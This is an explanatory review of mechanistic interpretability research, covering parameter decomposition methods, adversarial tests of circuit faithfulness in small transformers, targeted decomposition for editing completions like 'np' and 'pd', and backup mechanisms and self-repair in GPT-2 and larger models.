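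The loss keeps falling as the probability of "her" rises past 0.586, the target model's own value. It is 0.53 at that probability and 0.11 at 0.895. Training therefore pushes the circuit towards certainty instead of towards the target model's behaviour. A KL divergence at that position would avoid this. Bushnaq and colleagues mention it as an option, but they used the single-word loss for the circuits below.

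### Measuring influence between pieces

An attribution graph shows the selected subcomponents as nodes and the influence of one on another as edges. The strength of an edge is

*(direct rate of change) × (source's dot product with its input) × (source's importance)*

The rate of change is how much the later subcomponent's dot product changes as the earlier one's changes. "Direct" means the calculation blocks gradients through all other subcomponents. Suppose A directly raises C by 0.5 per unit, and also raises B by 2 per unit, which raises C by 0.4 per unit. The ordinary derivative of C with respect to A is 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3, but the direct one is 0.5. If A's dot product is 3 and its importance is 1, the edge from A to C has a strength of 1.5. The route through B appears as two separate edges, one from A to B and one from B to C.

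Like APD's attributions, these edges rely on gradients, which can greatly underestimate an influence that passes through saturated attention. The graph alone is also not enough to calculate the model's output, because an edge gives the size of an influence on one prompt, not the function that connects the two pieces.

### Six pieces or 150

The three kinds of masks produced circuits of very different sizes. The table shows the probability of "her" when the pieces outside each circuit are ablated in different ways.

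| Masks used for selection | Pieces | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to understand. Four of its pieces carry information about gender. Two of these are in the first layer's MLP block and respond at "princess". One of the two is also active on female names and other words associated with women. The other two gender pieces, a value piece and an output piece in the fourth layer's attention, then bring this information to "lost" and raise the probability of "her". The circuit's remaining two pieces, in the third layer's MLP block, respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

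These pieces do matter to the target model. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed only the attention output piece, the model's top prediction changed to "his". With everything else removed, the six pieces also predict "her" for "The lady lost her crown" with a probability of 0.895, although random masks reduce that to 0.275.

On the original prompt, the adversarial search pushes the probability below 0.0005 while leaving all six pieces fully in place, so these pieces do not guarantee the prediction regardless of what the rest of the network does. Random masks do not reveal this. They raise the probability to 0.969, which is consistent with the six pieces producing the prediction alone and the rest of the network only interfering.

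The six pieces also include none from the query or key matrices, which determine where attention goes. With everything else removed, the fourth layer presumably attends evenly to all available tokens. The circuit still works because only the "princess" position has a value piece to pass on. The 150-piece circuit contains query and key pieces, which the model generally uses to attend to the previous token. The small circuit therefore moves the right information to the right position without the query and key computation that directs it there in the target model.

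A second prompt, "The prince lost his crown", gives a further reason for doubt. The target model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512, and the same procedure again finds a six-piece circuit and a large one, this time with 160 pieces. The large circuits for the two prompts share 95 pieces at the same positions. The small circuits share none, even though both prompts contain the verb "lost" and each small circuit has two pieces that respond to it. These pieces are in the third layer for the "princess" prompt and in the first layer for the "prince" prompt. All four belong to the same pathway in the 150-piece circuit, so each small circuit seems to have kept a different part of that pathway.

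When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six "prince" pieces, the model predicted "his". Those pieces are also less specific to one gender, which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

### How far to trust the larger circuit

The contrast between 6 and 150 overstates the effect of the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the importance penalty a weight of 1.0 for the small circuit and 0.09 for the large one, and a heavier penalty alone would produce a smaller circuit.

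The right number of pieces may not be 150 either. The probability of 0.443 under attack is below the target model's 0.586, so the circuit still omits something relevant, and a longer search might do more damage, as it did for the full decomposition. But a search fitted to a single prompt may exploit interference among the candidates, and some of the 150 pieces may be there only to prevent that. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 probably play some role, because the optimisation would otherwise have dropped them, but this shows only that dropping them would have let the search do damage.

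They also treat the high scores of circuits selected without an adversary as a sign that these circuits are unfaithful. This is weak evidence, because the 150-piece circuit scores even higher, at 1.000, and the loss rewards high scores in every case. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also found a circuit that outperforms its model. It first isolated 79 attention heads that kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right label. Its final set of 189 heads, run alone, did better than the intact model, while random sets of heads did far worse. The six-piece circuit's collapse under attack is much better evidence against it than its high score.

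### How unimportant pieces can cancel

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition described the likely cause in a comment on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a post about a different pruning method. In a large network, one can get almost any output from very few remaining parts by choosing to remove many parts that matter but whose effects cancel.

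Suppose each piece changes the log odds of "her" by a fixed amount, where the log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else. The six pieces add 2.1. Of the other pieces, some add a total of 8 and others subtract a total of 9.8.

| What remains | Log odds | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.1 + 8 − 9.8 = 0.3 | 0.57 |
| The six pieces alone | 2.1 | 0.89 |
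| The six and the pieces in favour | 2.1 + 8 = 10.1 | 0.99996 |
| The six and the pieces against | 2.1 − 9.8 = −7.7 | 0.00045 |

These invented numbers are close to the measured ones. Removing all the other pieces changes the log odds by only 1.8, but their contributions total 17.8 if we ignore sign, and most of them cancel. Describing only the six pieces therefore leaves out most of what determines the prediction. It would also mislead anyone who edited the model, because an edit is unlikely to remove the positive and negative contributions equally.

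### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the comparison with the prompt "< u , v >". After "v", the target model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Selection with importances as masks left 14 pieces, and selection with an adversary left 158. The penalty weights were much closer here, at 0.1 and 0.05, so they explain less of the difference in circuit size. The 14-piece circuit predicts the bracket when all other pieces are removed but fails completely under attack.

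Both circuits contain two MLP output pieces that favour this particular kind of bracket. Removing just one from the target model lowers the bracket's probability to 0.158 or 0.243, depending on which, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then still predicts a closing mark, but favours other kinds, such as a round bracket.

The circuits differ in how information about the opening bracket reaches "v". In the larger circuit, attention in the second layer carries some of that information, which helps trigger a search for an opening bracket in the third layer. The route that Bushnaq and colleagues trace through the 14 pieces uses only the third layer's attention.

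They tested the second layer's role by removing its five attention output pieces at "v". In the target model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In the 158-piece circuit with adversarial masks, the same removal left it at 0.021. But with importances as masks, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as if the second layer's attention were irrelevant.

This is the most convincing result of the two cases, because the decisive measurement is an ordinary ablation of the target model with no adversary. However, probabilities near 1 can hide large changes in log odds. In the target model, the removal reduced the log odds by about 4.4. If the circuit's log odds had started at 13, the same reduction would still leave a probability of 0.9998. The masks may have preserved the second layer's effect while making it too small to see in the probability. Either way, a researcher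 who relied on that test would have reached the wrong conclusion.

### Sufficient and complete circuits

The six pieces are sufficient for the prediction, meaning that they can produce it without the others. But the target model normally uses many more pieces to compute it.

Circuit researchers have long recognised this distinction. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed that a circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal, where "faithful" has the lenient sense that the circuit alone behaves like the model. For completeness, as *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) restates it, one removes the same set of parts K from the circuit C and from the whole model M. The results should be close for every K within the circuit:

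*F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)*

The second-layer test in the bracket case is one such comparison. With importances as masks, the two sides are about 1.000 and 0.015, so the circuit fails. With adversarial masks, they are 0.021 and 0.015.

A circuit of six pieces has 64 subsets to check, but a circuit of 150 has about 10⁴⁵, so in practice researchers test only a few. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a single check that takes less compute. It removes the whole circuit and measures how much of the model's performance remains, which is none if the circuit is perfect.

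A circuit that survives an adversarial search can also be incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers connections that form an OR gate, where any one is enough to produce the result. The smallest faithful circuit keeps only one of these connections, although a complete circuit would include them all. While that one is intact, ablating the others can't change the output, so an adversarial search would not reveal that they are missing from the circuit.

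### Whether earlier circuits share the fault

Bushnaq and colleagues think the fault is likely wherever researchers select parts of a large network using masks without an adversary, as much of the circuit literature does. They think the weight masks of Cao and colleagues and of Csordás and colleagues are very unlikely to withstand adversarial ablation. However, they did not attack those masks or any circuit found by ACDC or Edge Pruning. They base their claim on the reasoning about cancellation and on the circuits they selected from their own decomposition.

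Their setting also makes the fault especially likely, because a circuit for one word in one prompt needs only a single chance cancellation to give the right answer. The masks of Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, had to work for many different sums. ACDC and Edge Pruning compare the circuit's full output with the model's and replace removed signals with those from a similar prompt, which leaves fewer ways to get the right answer by accident.

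The choice of loss affects how much circuits for the same task overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran Edge Pruning repeatedly on indirect object identification. When the loss rewarded only the correct name, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.06. With the usual KL divergence, the lowest overlap was 0.34, and the circuits were about 50% larger. So some of the arbitrariness of small circuits comes from rewarding a single answer, as the princess experiment did.

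Drori's experiments are the closest independent test of the claim. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, had trained transformers with mostly zero weights and pruned them to find small circuits for narrow tasks. Drori reproduced the main results on two-layer models and then looked for signs that the circuits were misleading:

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which a male name had to be followed by "is" and a female name by "when". About 30 nodes achieved more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for a similar level of performance on real pronouns.
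- In one pronoun circuit, attention was uniform, although the same head in the original model attended strongly to the name.
- Some nodes changed their roles. One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.
- In a task where the pronoun should match the first of two names, the pruning examples always paired a male with a female name. Many of the 77 successful runs found a circuit that chose the opposite of the second name's gender. It failed when both names had the same gender, while the original model still got 81% right.

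The last result shows that a sufficient circuit can follow a different rule than the model does, and the uniform attention resembles what the six-piece circuit seems to do. But Drori replaced removed activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues had used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given larger and more faithful circuits.

Drori found another way pruning can inflate a circuit's score. Before the final prediction, these models rescale their activations to a standard size. Removing most nodes makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. When Drori fixed the scale at the original model's values, the circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well. Fixing the scale improved behaviour on same-gender names in one model but made it worse in another. Bushnaq and colleagues' model uses a similar rescaling, which may have improved the performance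 of its six pieces too.

A commenter on Drori's post objected to its use of earlier findings that masks can extract working circuits from networks with random weights. The commenter compared this to finding a usable screw in a large enough pile of random metal, which does not prove that a screw's shape is no evidence of its purpose. The commenter was thinking of the lottery ticket hypothesis that random networks contain small subnetworks that train well. Drori replied that those subnetworks receive further training while the masked random networks do not, and the commenter conceded.

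Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested circuits from small image networks more rigorously, using software that can prove statements about a network's output over a continuous range of values. Circuits found by replacing removed activations with zeros or averages gave outputs close to the model's over the whole tested range of replacements in only 33% to 63% of cases. When the search required a proof at every step, all the circuits passed.

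This supports the suspicion that ordinary circuits are fragile, but the repair did not make them much larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the proven circuits had an average of 65.6 parts, against 65.1 for those found with zeros, and on handwritten digits they were smaller. The main drawback was that each CIFAR-10 circuit took about 90 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. So a large increase in size, like the one from 14 pieces to 158, is not inevitable, although these networks and their parts are very different from a language model's subcomponents.

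*CircuitKIT* reports a circuit for refusing requests in a language model. The circuit recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse when the removed activations were replaced with milder substitutes, but favoured compliance under harder ablation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found two circuits in GPT-2, each with more than 1,100 edges, that both scored 100% on indirect object identification but shared only 96 edges. A circuit with three edges scored 86.7%. The paper still regards such circuits as meaningful and causally relevant, but considers each one of many ways to perform the task rather than *the* mechanism.

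*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a more reassuring explanation of such differences, which is that different circuits can be incomplete samples of the same computation. The study used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits differed in structure, but they worked on each other's words, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. Similarly, the two small circuits in the princess and prince examples contain different parts of one verb pathway. On this explanation, the circuits are not spurious, but they are still incomplete.

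These results make it likely that many published circuits leave out parts that matter, especially circuits selected for one answer and tested with zero ablation. They do not show that most published circuits are as fragile as the six-piece one. Running the same adversarial search on those circuits would test this fairly directly. Methods that avoid masks also have problems. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders, a basis for attribution graphs, can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts.

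### When a small circuit is enough

Some conclusions require identifying only part of a mechanism. Csordás and colleagues removed the weights a network used for one sum and showed that it had learned addition twice. Their result holds even if the masks would fail an adversarial test.

A small circuit can also help researchers quickly find the main pathways in a larger one. The six pieces for "her" are almost exactly the most influential ones in the two strongest pathways of the 150-piece graph. The larger circuit is harder to use, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all of it.

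Claims about what a model does *not* use require much more evidence. If an auditor wants to show that a model ignored an applicant's gender when it recommended a loan, finding a small circuit that reaches the same recommendation without any gender-related components would prove only that the model could have ignored gender. In the bracket case, the same kind of evidence made the second layer's attention look irrelevant, even though removing that attention from the model nearly eliminated the correct prediction.

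## Decomposing only what serves chosen inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues had to decompose the whole model before they could find the circuits for "her" and for the closing bracket. That is wasteful for a researcher who cares about only a few behaviours. Training the decomposition only on inputs that show those behaviours would save work, but it doesn't reveal what the pieces do on other inputs, and it can produce pieces that misrepresent the chosen inputs too.

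### An induction circuit in a toy transformer

Christensen and Riggs extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, starting with a toy model that had two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks. Every input was a sequence of 64 tokens. A special token, written here as #, appeared once at a random position and again at the end, and the model had to predict the token that followed the first #. For a shorter sequence such as "k # d r a #", the answer is "d".

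This takes an induction head, which needs both layers. In the first layer, "d" attends to the # before it, which marks "d" as following a #. In the second layer, the final # attends to the marked "d" and copies it.

SPD's original importance predictors use information from only one position, which is a poor fit for attention. In the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", they might have to assign both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, even if only the later one matters for processing "manager". Christensen and Riggs therefore put a small attention layer in front of the predictors.

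Christensen and Riggs allowed 100 subcomponents per matrix. SPD used only one in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices. In the second layer's value matrix it used 11, about five of them at a time. They think this matrix needs more because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy, and a single direction can't separate that many.

The pieces were also important at the right positions. For example, the second layer's query piece was important only at the final #, and its key piece only at the token to be copied. With all unimportant pieces removed, the predictions diverged from the originals by about 0.0001. The attention pattern in the first layer changed much more, by 0.385, probably because most of that layer's attention has no effect on the final answer.

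### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Riggs then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size. However, a head without active query or key pieces still attends evenly to the available tokens, and the count does not include this attention. The same thing probably happens in the six-piece circuit for "her". For this reason, they declined to compare the size of their circuit with those from pruning methods.

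In the first layer's MLP block, two pieces were active only on "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Riggs edited the original weight matrix:

*new matrix = W − (ûᵀWv̂) ûv̂ᵀ*

Here û and v̂ are the piece's write and read directions, scaled to length 1. The number in brackets measures how strongly the whole matrix converts v̂ into û, so the edit removes that link even if several pieces contribute to it.

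Removing the link for "Woods" made "golf" much less likely but had little effect on unrelated facts. For "basketball", the edit worked best when it removed the links for both parts of the name. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed the association from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

Christensen and Riggs suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP block, whereas earlier work had located them nearer the middle of the network. They also show why editing is weak evidence about location. In the basketball example, the model still predicted the sport after they deleted the entire MLP block in which an edit would work best. Their own edit is better evidence because it removes a link instead of inserting one, but it shows only that the prediction depends on the first block.

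### Why a few prompts are not enough

With so little data, SPD can produce pieces that have nothing to do with how the model works. Given only the sentence about Tiger Woods, it could learn a few pieces in the last layer that write "golf" directly, and then mark nearly everything in earlier layers as unimportant. Christensen and Riggs often saw a similar pattern, with many pieces active in the last layer and very few elsewhere. On a large dataset, pieces like these would cause errors on other examples.

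To counter this, they replaced only a random selection of layers with ablated pieces at each step and left the others intact. A shortcut in the last layer then can't depend on the earlier layers being nearly empty, and it may conflict with their normal signals. They weighted these partial losses 100 times as heavily as the corresponding losses for the whole model. VPD later masked random selections of matrices too.

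Even a decomposition with no such shortcuts leaves the pieces undetermined on other inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed this with the toy network that compresses five inputs into two hidden activations, passes them through an identity matrix, and reconstructs the inputs. They decomposed it using only the second input.

Suppose that the first matrix turns the second input into (1, 0) and the third into (0.31, 0.95). The correct piece for the second input reads that input alone and writes (1, 0). A rival piece could read the second input plus three times the third:

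| Active input | Correct piece writes | Rival piece writes | Rest of the matrix, given the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Third | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (−2.69, 0.95) |

On the second input, the two pieces do the same thing and the rest of the matrix does nothing, so no ablation, even an adversarial one, can distinguish them there. But deleting the rival piece to remove the response to the second input would also change the third input's hidden vector from (0.31, 0.95) to (−2.69, 0.95).

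Vigouroux and Sharkey found this fault when they ran SPD on the second input alone. The pieces were accurate for that input but had arbitrary weights for the other four. SPD also produced many unnecessary pieces that were never active on the second input but still had sizeable weights for the other inputs.

### Two streams of data

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which trains on two streams of data. The target stream contains the inputs the researcher wants to explain, and the other contains ordinary data. At each step, tPD processes one batch from each stream, usually of equal size, and combines their gradients before updating the pieces.

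The method builds on VPD but gives the residual component a larger role. Instead of a small, unimportant remainder, it holds every mechanism that the target inputs don't need, so its treatment has to differ between the streams:

| | Target inputs | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | Ablated by random and adversarial amounts, down to their importances | Ablated by random amounts, down to their importances |
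| Residual component | Ablated by any amount, random or adversarial | Always kept in full |
| Importance penalty | Normal weight | Double weight |

Each of these rules excludes a different useless solution in the five-input network.

On the target input, tPD's attack can remove the residual component entirely, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the response to the second input by themselves. Without this attack, the residual component could contain the whole matrix. The output would then be right without any subcomponents, and the decomposition would explain nothing.

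If tPD also attacked the residual component on the other four inputs, the subcomponents would have to account for all five, which amounts to a full decomposition. Keeping the residual component in place on those four inputs lets it handle them.

The second stream and its importance penalty together exclude the rival piece. Matching the output is not enough to exclude it, because with an importance of 1 on the third input, the rival would stay in place and, together with the residual component, give exactly the original output. The penalty pushes the rival's importance towards 0, which allows random ablation. If the mask is then 0.5, the rival writes (1.5, 0), and the hidden vector becomes (−1.19, 0.95) instead of (0.31, 0.95). Training favours the correct piece because it writes nothing on the third input, so its importance can be 0 there without causing any error.

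The penalty has its usual purpose on the target stream. Vigouroux and Sharkey doubled it on the other stream because fewer pieces are active there. They left out VPD's penalty on the size of the residual component because that component is meant to hold most of the network.

### Recovering part of a toy network

With the second input as its target, tPD found one piece in each of the three matrices. In the first and last matrices, the pieces resembled those from a full decomposition. In the identity matrix, tPD found a piece that passes on the second input's hidden vector, although the full mechanism has rank two and passes on every hidden vector. When the target data contained the first three inputs, tPD recovered the whole identity matrix.

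tPD recovers only the part of a larger mechanism that the target data use. *making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives the example of a network that stores the time of day as the angle of a vector, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. A mechanism in this network adds three hours by rotating the vector 45°. If every target prompt mentioned noon, tPD could describe this mechanism as a single piece that converts noon to 3 p.m., without showing that it is a rotation.

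Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried tPD on the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, where they targeted three of the 100 mechanisms and recovered them. This shows that the residual component can hold many overlapping mechanisms without disturbing the targeted ones. Because Bhagat and colleagues' results cast doubt on what that network computes, the test is best understood as a comparison with Bushnaq and colleagues' full decomposition.

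### Two import statements

As their language model, Vigouroux and Sharkey used the four-layer transformer that VPD had already decomposed in full. Their target data was two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Python programmers nearly always continue these with "np" and "pd", and the model had memorised both. The other stream of data came from The Pile.

They decomposed the model for each prompt separately and for both together. The joint run found 77 pieces, 69 of which closely matched pieces from a single-prompt run. Adding a second prompt therefore changed few of the pieces needed for the first, which matters if researchers want to combine explanations of different inputs. This is an easy test, because the prompts follow the same pattern and differ in only one word.

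In the full decomposition, the same prompts activate at least 1,708 subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute such differences mainly to merging. Suppose two subcomponents of one matrix serve different functions in the full decomposition, but both have a dot product of 1 whenever "numpy" appears in the target data. A single subcomponent that responds to "numpy" and writes the sum of their outputs can replace them, with half the total importance. Elsewhere in The Pile, where the model may need only one of the two, the residual component performs the computation.

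The 77 pieces may therefore describe the model's computation on these two prompts well, but they are not necessarily the units it uses on other text. The small number also doesn't show that the full decomposition contains 1,600 unnecessary pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey recommend choosing target data that separate the mechanisms of interest but activate as few others as possible. In the example, prompts that need only one of the two subcomponents would make tPD more likely to keep them separate.

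Runs with different random seeds also differed. The write directions of query and key pieces agreed less between runs than the other directions did, and Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that query and key pieces drift together. If a query piece and a key piece both write (1, 0), the dot product that enters the attention score is 1, and it is still 1 if both write (0, 1). Ablation should limit this drift, because the learned pieces of one matrix also have to work with the original weights of the other, but it evidently doesn't prevent it completely.

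### A submodel for one programming language

Two fixed prompts use only a tiny part of what a language model can do, so Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried a much larger target. They used The Pile's CSS code, which sets the colours, fonts and layout of web pages. They removed the comments, most of which would have added ordinary prose to the target data.

The resulting submodel has 1,638 pieces, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition of the same model. Finding it took about 7% of the compute used for the full decomposition. If other subtasks need about the same amount, a researcher could study 14 of them before using more compute than a full decomposition.

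The submodel's KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and 2 or more on other languages. A divergence of 0.6 means that the submodel typically gives likely tokens about 55% of their original probability, while a divergence of 2 means about 14%. The submodel is therefore clearly specialised, but it only roughly reproduces the original model's CSS predictions.

Some of its pieces have easily recognisable functions. One in the first layer helps predict the hyphen in property names such as "background-color". In the last layer, one piece helps predict units such as "px" and "%" after numbers, and another is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ablated the hyphen piece, predictions also changed in some HTML and Python files, but only where those files contained snippets of CSS. These examples come from the texts on which each piece was most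 active, so they show the pieces' strongest effects more clearly than their weaker ones.

### Erasing and swapping completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey then decomposed a 12-layer transformer, again with the numpy and pandas prompts as targets. They used the pieces to make two kinds of edit and measured the side effects on ordinary text.

The simpler edit erased one of the two completions by ablating pieces that completion depended on. Training had prepared the decomposition for this fairly directly, because the importance penalty removes any piece the target prompts don't need, so ablating a remaining piece should damage a completion. During training on the other stream, ablating these pieces had also usually preserved the model's output on ordinary text.

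The second edit swapped the completions, so that the numpy prompt led to "pd" and the pandas prompt to "np". For this, Vigouroux and Sharkey exchanged the write directions of the corresponding pieces. With one piece for each library, the edit is

*u_n v_nᵀ + u_p v_pᵀ → u_p v_nᵀ + u_n v_pᵀ*

where n stands for numpy and p for pandas. The piece that reads "numpy" now writes what the pandas piece used to write, and vice versa. The total change to the weight matrix is

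*(u_p − u_n)(v_n − v_p)ᵀ*

This is a rank-one matrix. It changes the output only when the two pieces have different dot products with the input. On text that mentions neither library, both dot products should be close to 0, so the edit should have almost no effect.

The swap tests whether one piece's write direction works with another piece's read direction, which the training objective never required. During training, tPD only weakened pieces or left them alone, so each piece kept its own read and write directions. Even if both pieces are necessary, that alone gives no reason to expect the swap to work, because it also requires v_n to identify numpy, u_p to carry the information that leads to "pd", and the later layers to use that information even though it arrives after the wrong library name.

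Both edits worked with negligible side effects on other text, which is good evidence that the edited pieces capture what distinguishes the two completions. A swap reveals more about the rest of the computation when the pieces are in an early layer, because all later layers then have to process the exchanged information correctly. A piece in the last layer can raise the probability of "pd" almost directly, so swapping two such pieces would do little more than relabel the model's outputs.

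Vigouroux and Sharkey regard these edits as a first step towards changing a model based on its mechanisms. Existing methods for editing facts generally start from a researcher's definition of the fact, such as a subject, a relation and an object, and several rely on the assumption that MLP blocks store facts in a particular form. tPD needs only a set of inputs and requires no assumption about how or where the network stores the knowledge being edited.

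### The limits of a chosen target

Fixed phrases are easy to target because the researcher can be sure that the target data cover the behaviour. The numpy prompt, for example, is always the same three tokens, with one overwhelmingly likely continuation. A fact about Tiger Woods can be worded in many ways, and an edit based on one wording may fail on the others. Behaviours such as deception have no standard wording, and a researcher may not have examples of every form they take.

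The choice of data for the second stream also matters, because in tPD that stream protects only behaviours that occur in it often enough to affect training. A rare behaviour that resembles the target could therefore suffer without much effect on average performance on ordinary text. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports a similar problem with fine-tuning. When the researcher tried to remove German from the four-layer model using data that protected only English, LoRA damaged French and Spanish, even when it was confined to the matrix that contained the German piece.

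tPD can also leave backup copies of a targeted mechanism in the residual component, where an edit would miss them.

The lower compute requirements make larger models more practical, but every training step still runs the complete target model and several ablated versions of it on both streams. The largest published test of tPD used a 12-layer model. *Weights Read and Write Features* applied ASPD to Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, one matrix at a time. But ASPD leaves out the ablation losses, so its training doesn't check whether the model can do without arbitrary combinations of inactive pieces. tPD keeps that check for its target inputs, but nobody has yet shown that it works at a similar scale.

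## Networks with backup mechanisms

A network may have two mechanisms that can each produce the same output. Removing either one then changes little, so an ablation test can classify a working part as unused. This happens easily when the output saturates, meaning it is so close to its limit that further contributions barely change it.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and mechanisms A and B each add 6 to the log odds of the correct one. Without them the log odds are 0.

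| What remains | Log odds | Probability of the correct token | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 0.999994 | 0 |
| A alone or B alone | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Removing both does nearly 300 times as much damage as removing one.

A and B are both active in the intact model, whereas a dormant backup contributes nothing until the main mechanism fails. A description of the intact network can reasonably leave out the backup, but anyone who uses that description to predict the effect of deleting the main mechanism will get it wrong.

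### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered the best-known backups by accident. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they traced how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification, the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. They found three attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, and called them name movers.

To check for missed copies, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference (the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities) fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight heads with the most direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers.

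Only four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers before the ablation. Of the others, two copied both names equally, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

The final circuit had 26 heads, including the backups, but still failed the hardest completeness test. A search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 87% of the model's original logit difference.

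Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages the network to work without them.

### Compensation by later layers

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

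"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" tested a language model on 1,209 factual prompts. On each prompt, it ablated one layer by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the score of the model's top token. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less.

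In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's original contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLP blocks.

The MLP response does not require a backup mechanism. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to a token's score and a later MLP block subtracts half of whatever that layer adds. The net contribution is 1, so removing the attention layer lowers the score by 1, not 2. The MLP block has stopped subtracting, which can look like compensation.

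Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The rest of the network often compensated, but incompletely, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so the ablation improved the prediction.

They attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to the rescaling of activations before the final prediction. This rescaling amplifies whatever remains, as it does in Drori's pruned circuits.

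More recent work suggests that some compensation is part of normal processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and stronger contributions were corrected more. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. But GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so this correction can't explain the backup name movers.

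### Finding a dormant backup

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three of GPT-2's name movers, which reduced the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

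Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if one examines each part only in the intact model. They therefore score each part by

*(effect of removing it after the main parts are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)*

In the example with A and B, removing B raises the KL divergence by 0.002 if the model is intact and by 0.69 if A is already gone.

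This score identified the eight known backups with an accuracy of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best score based on the intact model reached 0.665. Accuracy fell to 0.40 when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth. The signal therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the removal disrupts the model.

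The method requires the researcher to already know the main parts. The evidence is also weaker for other circuits. Across 12 further tests, the rank correlation between the score and the measured repair averaged only about 0.12, although it was positive in 11 of them.

### Replacing activations and removing weights

A part can look dispensable even when nothing compensates for its loss. Circuit searches usually replace a part's activation with its value on another prompt, while parameter decomposition removes weights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that these two operations measure different things.

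The theory describes a network that decides by whether a score is positive or negative, where the score is the sum of a base value and the contributions of several parts. In one example, the base value is 0.5 and there are three parts, each contributing 1 on a first input and −0.5 on a second. The scores are then 3.5 and −1, and both decisions are correct. The table shows how different changes affect the second input's score.

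| Change | Score on the second input | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Correct |
| Replace one part's contribution with its value on the first input | 0.5 | Flipped |
| Remove one part | −0.5 | Correct |
| Remove all three parts | 0.5 | Flipped |

Replacing any single part flips the decision, but removing it does not. Each part's contribution stays the same whatever happens to the others, so no repair is involved.

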